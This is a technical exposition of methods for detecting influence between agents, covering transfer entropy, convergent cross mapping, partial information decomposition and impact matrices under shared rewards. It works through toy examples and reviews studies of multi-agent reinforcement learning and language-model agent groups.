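Suppose agent 1 chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at every step, and agent 2 copies agent 1's previous action 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Agent 2's own past doesn't help to predict its next action, so the uncertainty about that action is 1 bit. Knowing agent 1's previous action reduces it to 0.47 bits, so T(1→2) is 0.53 bits. T(2→1) is zero because nothing predicts agent 1's coin tosses.

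Conditioning on agent 2's own past matters when behaviour repeats. If both agents alternate between 0 and 1, agent 1's present action and agent 2's next one share 1 bit of mutual information. But agent 2's last action predicts its next one perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero. Schreiber found the same pattern in a simulated chain of cells, where each cell's next value depended partly on its neighbour's. At one coupling strength the cells settled into a two-step cycle, with a mutual information of 1 bit and a transfer entropy of zero. Schreiber counts the zero as correct, since the cells were exchanging no new information. But each cell's rule still depended on its neighbour, so changing the neighbour's value would have had an effect. Transfer entropy, like the mutual information between drivers who always keep right, can only detect influence on behaviour that varies unpredictably.

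It also needs a lot of data. With five actions and three steps of memory for each agent, the analyst has to estimate the frequencies of 78,125 (5⁷) combinations. In a short record, most of these never occur, and chance patterns among the rest look like information.

### Convergent cross mapping

Transfer entropy can also miss influence in systems that follow fixed rules with little randomness. If agent 1 drives agent 2, agent 2's own past may already contain everything about agent 1 that helps predict agent 2's next step, so agent 1's past adds nothing. Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) raised this objection in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* against Granger causality, an older method that also tests whether one series improves forecasts of another. Their alternative, convergent cross mapping, uses the history of the effect to estimate the cause. For example, weather affects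 fish populations, so we can partly reconstruct the weather from fish records, but not the reverse.

Krakovská, Jakubík and colleagues (2016), in *Causality studied in reconstructed state space*, set out the algorithm. To test whether agent 1 influences agent 2:

1. **Delay embedding.** For each moment t, list agent 2's position at t together with a few earlier positions, such as those at t − 1 and t − 2. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens gives the reason for this step: in a deterministic system, enough past values of one variable usually identify the state of the whole system, including whatever drives that variable.
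2. **Nearest neighbours.** Find the moments in the record when agent 2's recent history was most like its history at t. If each list has three positions, take the four closest matches.
3. **Prediction.** Look up where agent 1 was at those four moments and average the positions, giving closer matches more weight. The average is the estimate of agent 1's position at t.
4. **Scoring.** Repeat this for every t and calculate the correlation between the estimates and agent 1's true positions.
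5. **Convergence.** Repeat everything with longer and longer stretches of the record.

If agent 1 stood at 10, 11, 11 and 12 in the four matching moments, the estimate is about 11 and probably good. If it stood at 2, 7, 14 and 19, agent 2's history reveals little about agent 1's position. A longer record contains closer matches, so the correlation should keep rising towards a ceiling if agent 1 really influences agent 2. A statistical association without influence can also give a positive correlation, but that correlation should not keep rising with more data. To test for influence in the other direction, the analyst swaps the two agents.

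Sugihara and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simulated species that affected each other, one about five times as strongly as the other. The correlation between the populations over 1,000 steps was only 0.005, but cross mapping detected influence in both directions, and its accuracy rose faster for the stronger effect. In records of Californian fisheries, it detected no influence between sardine and anchovy catches, but it did detect an influence of sea temperature on both.

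### Common drivers, synchrony and symmetry

Suppose an unrecorded coin toss at each step determines agent 1's action immediately and agent 2's action one step later. Agent 1's last action then perfectly predicts agent 2's next one, so the transfer entropy T(1→2) is 1 bit even though neither agent affects the other. Schreiber acknowledged this problem in data from a sleeping patient. Transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate, but he noted that both might be responding to an outside trigger.

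If the analyst has recorded the coin, conditioning on it reduces the transfer entropy to zero. That is correct here, but the transfer entropy would also be zero if agent 2 really copied agent 1 and agent 1 always followed the coin, because agent 1's action adds no information once the coin is known. The analyst could not distinguish these two cases from any record, but could do so by changing agent 1's action once.

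Sugihara and colleagues claimed that cross mapping can distinguish real interaction from a shared driver, and showed this in a model of two fish populations that responded to the same environment. But in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, Cobey and Baskerville (2016) found that the original method inferred interactions between independent disease strains whenever their outbreaks rose and fell at similar frequencies. Other criteria for convergence removed that error, but the method remained sensitive to random noise.

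In *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026) simulated ten years of case counts for two viruses that both spread more easily in winter. They generated 100 datasets for each of 18 combinations of interaction strength and duration. When the viruses interacted, transfer entropy detected it 92.1% of the time and cross mapping 72.1%. When they didn't, each method wrongly reported an interaction about 67% of the time. If half of all pairs of viruses interacted, a positive result would be right 58% of the time with transfer entropy and 52% with cross mapping, which is hardly better than guessing. The shared season is a likely reason for the false positives, though the simulations also included random variation in transmission and reporting.

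Near-synchrony causes opposite errors in transfer entropy and cross mapping. If agent 2 follows agent 1 so closely that either position can be worked out from the other, agent 1's past doesn't help predict agent 2 beyond what agent 2's own past provides, and the transfer entropy is zero. Cross mapping succeeds in both directions, so one-way influence looks mutual. Krakovská and colleagues saw this in pairs of chaotic systems where one drove the other. In their first example, cross mapping identified the driver until the coupling strength reached about 0.7, where the two systems synchronized.

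Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, proposed checking the time delay at which each agent's history best estimates the other's behaviour. An effect can contain information only about what its cause has already done. If agent 2's history most accurately estimates where agent 1 was a moment earlier, while agent 1's history most accurately estimates where agent 2 will be a moment later, then agent 2 is following agent 1. *A framework for identifying factors controlling cyanobacterium Microcystis flos‐aquae blooms*, which applies this rule to algae, adds that if both estimates are about equally good and best at zero delay, a strong outside driver is probably acting on both agents.

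Symmetry can hide influence altogether. Suppose agent 2 slows down when agent 1 comes within 3 metres on either side. Moments when agent 2 has similar histories will then include some with agent 1 at −3 and others with agent 1 at +3, so cross mapping averages these positions to 0 and fails to locate agent 1. Transfer entropy also misses the influence if the record shows only which side agent 1 was on. *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos whose path circles two matching lobes. One of its three variables behaves identically on both lobes, so its history can't show which lobe the system is on, and cross mapping makes two-way influence look one-way.

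### Three predators and a pendulum

In an early use of cross mapping on learning agents, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, questioned the assumption that a team that does well must be coordinating. Three predators hunted one prey in a bounded two-dimensional area. The prey could accelerate 33% faster than a predator and had a 25% higher top speed, so a lone predator had little chance. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three received the same reward. The researchers compared three kinds of predator:

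- **Chasers** accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored each other.
- **Spring predators** also headed for the prey, but simulated springs linked their positions and velocities.
- **Trained predators** learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent its own policy but trains it using information about every agent's state and actions.

Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each. The researchers then recorded ten test episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind of predator.

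The prey is a common driver because all three predators react to it. To remove this confounder, Barton and colleagues replaced one predator's movements during testing with those of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically and does not respond to the prey. If the other predators' movements still contained information about that predator's movements, the shared prey could not explain it.

| Predators | Average reward (standard deviation) | Influence of the replaced predator |
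|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 (0.66) | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring predators | 4.29 (0.92) | Strong, and clearer with more data |
| Trained predators | 13.70 (2.57) | Barely more than for chasers |

(The paper calls these rewards "log scaled", but it also puts the trained predators' advantage at roughly a factor of ten, which fits ordinary numbers better. The ranking is the same either way.)

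Barton and colleagues conclude that the trained predators performed well without coordinating. But they define collaboration as the amount of causal influence between agents, so the conclusion partly follows from the definition. Agents can coordinate through fixed roles without reacting to each other. One predator might have learned to chase the prey from behind and another to cut off its escape, each looking only at the prey. Replacing one of them would then have no detectable effect on the others' movements, which is what the researchers found. Mixing predators from separate training runs would test this explanation. If the reward fell, the predators must have learned roles that fitted together, and if it stayed the same, they were probably just better individual hunters.

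Another possibility is that the trained predators had no useful response to a replacement that swung about on its own, because they had learned alongside teammates that were learning to catch the prey. A spring pulls on its partner however the partner moves, so the strong result for spring predators shows that cross mapping can detect a built-in link, but not that it would detect a learned response to a familiar teammate. A fairer replacement would replay a trained predator's movements from a different episode, which would look familiar but have no connection to the present prey. The test episodes were also 80 times as long as the training episodes, so the predators may have spent much of the time in unfamiliar situations.

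The result for the chasers raises a doubt about the method's sensitivity. The prey had learned to avoid predators, so the pendulum could have changed where the prey moved, and the chasers would have followed. Sugihara and colleagues count such indirect effects as causal. Either the prey hardly reacted to the pendulum, or cross mapping missed a weak influence, in which case it could have missed one among the trained predators too. The experiment does show that a high team reward is poor evidence that agents are reacting to each other, but it doesn't establish whether these agents were coordinating.

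In a follow-up, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed using the cross-mapping score as a training signal. They gave no results, and thought agents trained to maximize the score would probably fall into complicated oscillations and ignore the task.

### Influence that no pair of agents reveals

Everything so far compares two agents at a time. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin to choose an action, and agent 3 then plays 1 if their actions differed and 0 if they matched (the exclusive-or rule).

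| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3's next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the uncertainty about agent 3's action is 1 bit. If we learn only agent 1's action, agent 3 is still equally likely to play 0 or 1, so the transfer entropy from agent 1 is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The same is true of agent 2. If we learn both actions, no uncertainty remains, so together they provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use this example to criticize networks based on pairwise transfer entropies, which would show these three agents as unconnected.

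Conditioning reveals the influence but makes it hard to attribute. Once we know the action of either agent 1 or agent 2, the other's action removes the whole remaining bit of uncertainty about agent 3's. Crediting each agent with 1 bit gives a total of 2 bits, although agent 3's action contains only one. An experiment that intervened only on agent 1 would find no effect on average, because agent 2 would still choose by coin toss, leaving agent 3's action unpredictable. The effect appears only if we hold agent 2's action fixed while changing agent 1's, as TIM does with action values.

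Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information, which the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. Three quantities that we can calculate from data constrain the four parts:

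- I(X1; Y) = redundant + unique to X1
- I(X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X2
- I(X1, X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

In the simplest cases, all the information is of one kind:

| Rule for agent 3 | From agent 1 alone | From agent 2 alone | From both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies agents 1 and 2, who always act alike | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Copies agent 1 and ignores agent 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
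| Plays 1 if agents 1 and 2 differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

These equations also explain the double counting. Conditioning on agent 2 removes the information the two agents share but leaves agent 1's unique information mixed with the synergy. James and colleagues therefore accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject its usual interpretation as information flowing from one process to another.

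*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) builds a method on this division and compares it with older ones on 17 problems. The new method identified the right links in all 17, a conditional form of transfer entropy in 14, and cross mapping in 6. Cross mapping missed a synergistic cause, and transfer entropy found it but couldn't tell it from a unique one. Both failed when the systems were synchronized.

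The new method also calculates a "causality leak", the uncertainty about the target that the recorded variables leave unexplained. A low leak doesn't rule out an unrecorded cause. In the example of the unrecorded coin, agent 1's action predicts agent 2's perfectly, so the leak is zero even though the coin causes both actions.

### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded when the guesses added up to a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. The agents could not communicate, see each other's guesses or learn the group's size.

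Agents that all act alike usually fail. If ten agents' guesses must add up to 253 and everyone guesses 25, the total is 250. If everyone then switches to 26, the total is 260. The group could reach 253 if seven agents kept guessing 25 while the other three switched to 26.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition also gave each agent a character with an occupation and a personality. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

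The analysis recorded each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, and for most tests reduced this to "high" or "low". Three of the tests were:

- **Pairs.** How much do two agents' present guesses jointly reveal about their next two guesses that neither reveals alone? Riedl took the median over all pairs in the group.
- **Whole group.** How much does the group's present error reveal about its next error, after subtracting what each agent's guess reveals about it? A positive result means synergy. Redundancy counts against it, because information that all ten agents share gets subtracted ten times.
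- **Triplets.** How well do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and how much better than the best pair among them?

The feedback is a common driver, since every agent sees the same words after each round. Riedl therefore compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any individual roles, and rearranging short blocks of rounds disrupts how the agents' behaviour develops together. In further checks, Riedl removed trends over time or used simulated naive agents that halve the range as a baseline. Groups of these naive agents solved the task only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

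The evidence for synergy is mixed. On the whole-group test, about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl pooled the groups, the corrected scores were above zero in all three conditions. This suggests a small average effect, but it doesn't identify particular groups as synergistic. The pair test was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups whose agents had to think about the others.

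The ranking of the conditions also depends on the control. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed time trends, the pair test showed synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third (p = 0.991). With the naive agents as the baseline, only the third condition passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this baseline stricter because it removes whatever independent agents would do in response to the feedback. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the finding needs replication because it reverses between two reasonable controls.

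The triplet test showed a clearer difference, with three agents' guesses helping to predict the group's next error only when agents were told to think about the others. Adding the third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, so Riedl attributes the groups' stability to pairwise alignment rather than more complex synergy. Agents also differed from each other more consistently with personas than without, and most consistently when they were also told to think about the others.

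### Synergy and redundancy together

Despite these differences, success did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would succeed. Struggling groups play more rounds, which gives them more time to develop complex patterns and could make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl used only the first ten rounds and gave extra weight to some groups to compensate for the 23% that had finished earlier.

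Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their product did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of synergy multiplies the odds of success by some factor, and each additional unit of redundancy makes that factor about 27% larger (e^0.24 ≈ 1.27). Riedl's explanation is that redundancy keeps the agents aimed at the same target while synergy lets them make different, complementary adjustments. In the example above, all ten agents must respond to "too low", but only three of them should raise their guesses.

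This is an association, because Riedl assigned the prompts at random but could not assign synergy or redundancy, and something else about a group could affect both its guessing pattern and its success. A further analysis estimated how much the instruction to think about others improved success by increasing synergy. The estimate was positive but uncertain (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table shows the percentage that succeeded:

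| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas helped every model, but the further instruction raised success only for Llama 70B, and by two points. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops because the feedback contradicted their search. If 8 had been too low and 9 too high, they could find no whole number between them, and did not realise that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

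### The disagreement over what counts as synergy

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They point out that researchers use "synergy" for interactions inside a language model, the gains of agent teams and the benefits of people working with AI. Without a common criterion, nobody can compare such claims or show that one is false. A higher team score alone would not meet their criterion, because it could come from one very good agent.

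The difficulty is that the decomposition has four unknown parts and only three equations. Researchers have to add a definition, usually of redundancy, and they disagree about which. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y). Suppose agents 1 and 2 toss separate coins and the target is simply the pair of results. Each agent provides 1 bit, and together they provide 2. Two definitions then give opposite answers:

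| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each agent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two amounts | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Zero, because the coins are unrelated | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second answer seems more natural here, since each agent reveals its own coin and nothing about the other's. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the first definition can yield redundancy between unrelated sources. They add that no definition suits every purpose, because some properties researchers want are incompatible. They recommend choosing a definition that fits the problem and checking the result against other definitions.

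The choice of redundancy definition affects Riedl's pair test because its target is also a pair, the two agents' next guesses. If two unconnected agents each repeat their last "high" or "low" 90% of the time, each agent's present guess provides 0.53 bits about the pair of next guesses, and together they provide 1.06. The smaller-amount definition counts 0.53 bits as redundant and the other 0.53 as synergistic, although the agents are independent. Williams and Beer's original definition gives the same result, so the agreement Riedl found between the two definitions can't rule out this kind of false synergy. Subtracting the shuffled score may not remove all of it either, because shuffling the rounds in blocks of two leaves about half of the repetition intact. Another reason to take the naive-agent baseline seriously is that it removes habits that come from following the feedback independently.

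Riedl and Rosas also write that prompting agents to think about others shifts a group towards synergy. Riedl's main pair test found significant synergy in fewer of the groups given this prompt than in either of the other conditions, so the claim depends on the stricter baseline.

A full decomposition is infeasible for groups of ten under any definition, because the number of parts grows so quickly that Riedl and Rosas consider the calculation intractable for six or more sources. Analysts can study pairs or triplets instead, but will miss an effect that requires four agents. The whole-group test can detect such an effect, unless redundancy among the agents is large enough to cancel it.

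## What a shared reward hides

The three predators in the previous section all received the same reward, and the ten guessing agents succeeded or failed as a group. Designers often share rewards deliberately, because agents that earn only their own rewards may neglect work that benefits others, as the agents in Cleanup neglected the river. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, describe combining everyone's rewards as the simplest way to make a group cooperate, because any loss to the group becomes a loss to every agent. But when rewards are combined, a measure of influence on returns can no longer show which agents affect which.

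### Why all the columns become identical

Pieroth and colleagues tested TIM on agents with individual rewards. The effect of a shared reward follows from their definitions, but it is not one of their reported results. Suppose all N agents receive the same reward for every state and joint action.

1. Every agent has the same average reward and expects the same future rewards after any state and joint action. Their action values are therefore identical: Q_1(s, a) = Q_2(s, a) = … = Q_N(s, a).
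2. Agent i's impact sample on agent j is the range of Q_j as i's action varies. Since all the Qs are the same, this range is the same for every j.
3. SIM and TIM average the impact samples with weights that depend on the states and joint actions, but not on j. So TIM_i→1 = TIM_i→2 = … = TIM_i→N.

(With discounted rewards, the agents must also use the same discount factor.)

The last line includes agent i itself, so its impact on any teammate equals its impact on itself. The impact matrix therefore has N identical columns, and its N² entries take at most N different values. Dividing any row by its total gives 1/N in every cell, whatever the game, so agent i can't use the row shares as intended, to decide which teammates to consider before acting. The column shares still rank the agents by how much each could change the team's return.

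A different formula would not recover the missing links. Pieroth and colleagues require any influence measure to be positive exactly when agent i's action can change agent j's action value. If everyone has the same action value, agent i's action can change it for every j or for none, so each row is either all positive or all zero. The graph in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* links agent j to the agents that can affect its action value, so with a shared reward, an agent that can affect the total is again linked to everyone.

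### Games A and B become the same game

In game A, agent 1 earns 2·a1 and agent 2 earns a2 + 3·a1. In game B, they earn 5·a1 and a2. If both agents receive the sum, each gets 5·a1 + a2 in either game. The cells below give an agent's impact on agent 1 and then on agent 2:

| | Game A, separate rewards | Game B, separate rewards | Either game, summed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of agent 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |
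| Influence of agent 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

We can still see that agent 1 matters five times as much to the team as agent 2, but not that most of agent 1's effect falls on agent 2 in game A and none of it does in game B.

More data would not distinguish game A from game B. For any number c, the rewards r1 = c·a1 and r2 = a2 + (5 − c)·a1 add up to the same total, a2 + 5·a1. Game A has c = 2 and game B has c = 5. With c = 10, agent 1 gains 10 by playing 1, and agent 2 loses 5. Every record of states, actions and the shared reward would look the same in all these games, and so would the result of every experiment on the agents' actions.

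Summing rewards can hide an agent's influence entirely. Suppose agent 1's action raises its own reward by 1 and lowers agent 2's by 1. With separate rewards, its impact on each agent is 1, but with summed rewards its impact is 0 because the total never changes. If the policies stay the same, the team's action value is the sum of the individual action values. The range of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranges, so an agent's impact on the total is at most the sum of its impacts on the individual agents. It is smaller when gains to some agents offset losses to others.

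The matrix's identical columns are correct if agent 2 actually receives the total as its reward, since it then gains 5 when agent 1 plays 1. They are misleading when the total combines outcomes that people care about separately, such as the delays that automated cars cause different drivers.

### Sharing only part of the reward

Designers can also mix each agent's own reward with the team average:

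mixed reward of agent i = (1 − w) · r_i + w · (team average)

At w = 0 the rewards are separate, and at w = 1 they are fully shared. The team average in both games is 2.5·a1 + 0.5·a2. In game A, agent 1's impact on agent 2 is therefore 3(1 − w) + 2.5w, and in game B it is 2.5w. The difference is 3(1 − w):

| w | Game A | Game B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
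| 0.9 | 2.55 | 2.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.505 | 2.475 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

An estimated impact can be wrong by up to twice the largest error in the learned action values. If that largest error is 0.1, estimates at w = 0.5 still distinguish the games, because game A's estimate is at least 2.55 and game B's is at most 1.45. At w = 0.9, game A's estimate could be as low as 2.35 and game B's as high as 2.45, so an estimate of 2.4 would fit either game.

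An analyst who knows w and every agent's mixed reward can recover the original rewards exactly, as long as w is below 1. Mixing leaves the team average unchanged and multiplies each agent's distance from it by 1 − w, so dividing by 1 − w restores the original distance. The division also magnifies any error in the differences between agents, making it ten times as large at w = 0.9.

*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) mixes in the sum of the rewards instead of the average. This makes both impacts larger but leaves the difference between games A and B at 3(1 − w).

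Cooperation may not require full sharing. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, s = 1/n gives everyone the team average. They look for the largest s at which agents trained on their own mixed rewards still do as well as the best-performing groups. In one seven-agent environment, the total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards, 540 when they kept 29%, and 524 when they kept 22%. Keeping 29% corresponds to a w of about 0.83, so about a sixth of every difference between the agents' rewards remained. Sharing more than this brought no clear benefit in this environment, though there were only five training runs for each setting.

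### Why estimated columns may still differ

With a fully shared reward, the true action values are the same for every agent. Agents that learn these values separately will rarely arrive at identical estimates, but the differences are estimation error, not evidence that an agent influences one teammate more than another.

One cause is estimation error. The agents' critics, the models that estimate action values, may start from different random settings or learn from different samples. The same error bound applies to each critic, so two entries in the same row can differ by up to four times the larger of the two critics' errors. If the entries are 5.2 and 4.8, at least one critic must have some action value wrong by 0.1 or more. Comparing columns is therefore an easy way to check the critics in a shared-reward game. Matching columns don't prove that the critics are accurate, though, because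 errors push small impacts upwards in every column.

The other cause is unequal information. Pieroth and colleagues give every critic the full state and all the agents' actions, but many training methods give a critic only its own agent's observations and actions. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that such a decentralized critic converges to the values of a fully informed critic, averaged over the information the decentralized critic does not receive.

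In our example, both agents receive 5·a1 + a2 and play 0 or 1 with equal probability. If each critic takes only its own agent's action as input, agent 1's critic learns 5·a1 + 0.5 and agent 2's learns a2 + 2.5, apart from the constant that average-reward methods subtract. Neither critic captures the other agent's influence, so the impact matrix has rows (5, 0) and (0, 1). Game B with separate rewards gives the same matrix, so an analyst could conclude that the agents were independent even if the shared reward came from game A.

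Critics that receive every agent's action can still receive different information about the state. Suppose the team earns 1 when agent 1's action matches a coin toss. A critic that receives the result of the toss estimates agent 1's impact as 1, while a critic that doesn't receive it estimates the impact as 0, because each action matches the toss half the time.

Successful training does not reveal this. The same paper proves that centralized and decentralized critics, once they have converged, give the agents the same updates on average. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms this result for critics that use the agents' histories, but shows that critics given only the true current state can bias the updates when the agents see only part of that state and rely on memory.

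### Matching perfectly and matching by chance

Even a perfectly estimated matrix can't show whether a team is coordinating. Take a game with the payoffs that Chen and colleagues used for Pure Coordination, where both agents earn 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Whatever agent 2 plays, agent 1 can produce a match or a mismatch, so its impact sample is always 1. The same is true of agent 2. Every entry in the matrix is therefore 1, however the agents behave:

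| How the agents play | Team reward | Every TIM entry |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 0.5 | 1 |
| One always plays 0, the other always plays 1 | 0 | 1 |

(TIM's theory requires every action to have some probability, but an occasional exception to "always" would leave the entries at 1.)

TIM is high here because the agents need to coordinate, and it stays high whether or not they succeed. Level of Influence had a related problem, because it gave the same score to the Alice that matched Bob perfectly and the Alice that ignored him.

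Garrido-Merchán explains that an analyst can find the correct best value of a shared-reward game by treating it as a single decision problem, as if one planner chose the joint action, but that value doesn't show which action each agent will choose. In the matching game, the best value is 1, and the agents can achieve it by both playing 0 or both playing 1. Separate learners have to settle on one of these between themselves, and may fail.

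### Backups and bottlenecks

TIM is also a poor guide to contribution. Suppose two agents each act 90% of the time, independently, and the team earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. If either agent can complete the task alone, agent 1's choice matters only when agent 2 fails to act, which happens 10% of the time. If the task needs both agents, agent 1's choice matters only when agent 2 acts, which happens 90% of the time.

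| Task | Average team reward | TIM of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Both agents are needed | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The agents score lower in the task where the team does better. The scores are also not shares of the reward, since they add up to 0.2 in the first task and 1.8 in the second. Adding a third agent that also acts 90% of the time and can complete the first task alone lowers each agent's score to 0.01, because an agent's choice then matters only when the other two both fail. All three scores are low, so removing every low-scoring agent would remove the whole team.

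An agent can even score highly while doing almost nothing. In the task that needs both agents, suppose agent 1 acts 99% of the time and agent 2 only 1%. Agent 1's TIM is 0.01, because its effort is almost always wasted. Agent 2's is 0.99, because it could nearly always complete the task by acting. The column ranking correctly identifies agent 2 as the agent whose choice could change the result most, but that differs from how much agent 2 contributes to the result. Measures such as the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could be assembled, address the problem of backups by also considering smaller teams.

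### Two systems with identical rewards

The examples so far assume that the analyst knows the agents' actions as well as the team's reward. An analyst who knows only the rewards can learn much less. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several language models produce outputs, a mechanism turns them into one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Its first proposition is that the distribution of the reward cannot reveal which agent determined it.

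The proof uses two small systems. In both, agents 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin and output 0 or 1, and the reward equals the output that the mechanism selects. The first system always selects agent 1's output, and the second always selects agent 2's.

| Agent 1's output | Agent 2's output | Reward in the first system | Reward in the second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
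| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the reward is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both systems. To measure agent 1's contribution, Ben-Gal and Tong take the expected reward given its output and subtract the overall average:

E[G | A1] − E[G]

where G is the reward and A1 is agent 1's output. In the first system this is +½ when agent 1 outputs 1 and −½ when it outputs 0. In the second it is always 0, because the reward depends only on agent 2's coin. Any formula that uses only the distribution of rewards has the same input in both systems and must return the same answer, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

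Ben-Gal and Tong acknowledge that economists observed decades ago that a firm may be unable to tell who did the work if it sees only what a team produces. They cite Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's 1972 work on team production and Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on moral hazard in teams.

The paper also notes that the proposition does not extend to data that pair each reward with the agents' actions, because such data do identify this contribution. In the example, a single run in which the outputs differ is enough. If agent 1 outputs 1, agent 2 outputs 0 and the reward is 1, the mechanism must have selected agent 1's output. For larger systems, the paper proves that a sufficiently flexible critic with unlimited data can learn the expected reward given any group of agents' outputs. During training, the analyst hides the outputs of randomly chosen agents and has the critic predict the reward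 from the rest.

TIM uses this paired information, so it distinguishes the two systems. Agent 1's row is (1, 1) in the first system and (0, 0) in the second. Pairing rewards with actions therefore makes it possible to identify who determined the team's reward. These pairs can't show whose individual reward an agent changed, because games A and B produce the same pairs of actions and shared rewards.

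Even for the team's reward, pairing works only if the record includes enough variation. If both agents copied the same coin flips, their outputs would never differ, and the two systems would produce identical records. An analyst would have to change one agent's output to tell the systems apart.

### Influence on actions and states

Measures of influence on actions and states don't use rewards at all, so sharing the reward cannot make their columns identical. If agent 2 copies agent 1, the mutual information between their actions is the same whether they earn separate rewards or the total. (The shared reward may lead the agents to learn different behaviour, and the measured influence will then change with it.)

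*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a measure to give agents that share a reward different training signals. A learned model predicts how much each state variable that responds directly to actions will change after the agent's action. The method subtracts the average predicted change over the actions that the agent's policy might have chosen, then weights the difference for each variable and uses the results in an intrinsic reward for that agent. If an agent pushes a box 3 metres and its usual actions would have moved the box 1 metre on average, the difference for that variable is 2. The formula uses the absolute size of each change, so the difference would also be 2 if the agent pushed the box 3 metres in the wrong direction for the team.

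Similar measures can detect an agent that has stopped taking part. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a system in which a "meta-thinking" language-model agent works with a reasoning agent. To measure the influence of one step in their conversation, the researchers prevent the model from using that step and measure how much the later reasoning changes. A small change suggests that the step had little effect. The study calls the reasoning agent lazy because, after training, it had much less influence than the meta-thinking agent. With instructions that discouraged trivial responses, its influence was still lower than before training. This test can detect an agent whose steps are ignored, but a misleading step could change the later reasoning as much as a useful one.

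To find out whether influence helped, we have to include the reward, as Teng and colleagues do in their bonus for automated cars. This works with a shared reward, but it can only show whether the influence helped the team. Suppose car 1's braking makes car 2 change lane, which saves car 2 three seconds but delays car 3 by three seconds. The team's total is unchanged, so we can still see the influence on car 2's action but not car 2's gain or car 3's loss.

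### Keeping the rewards separate

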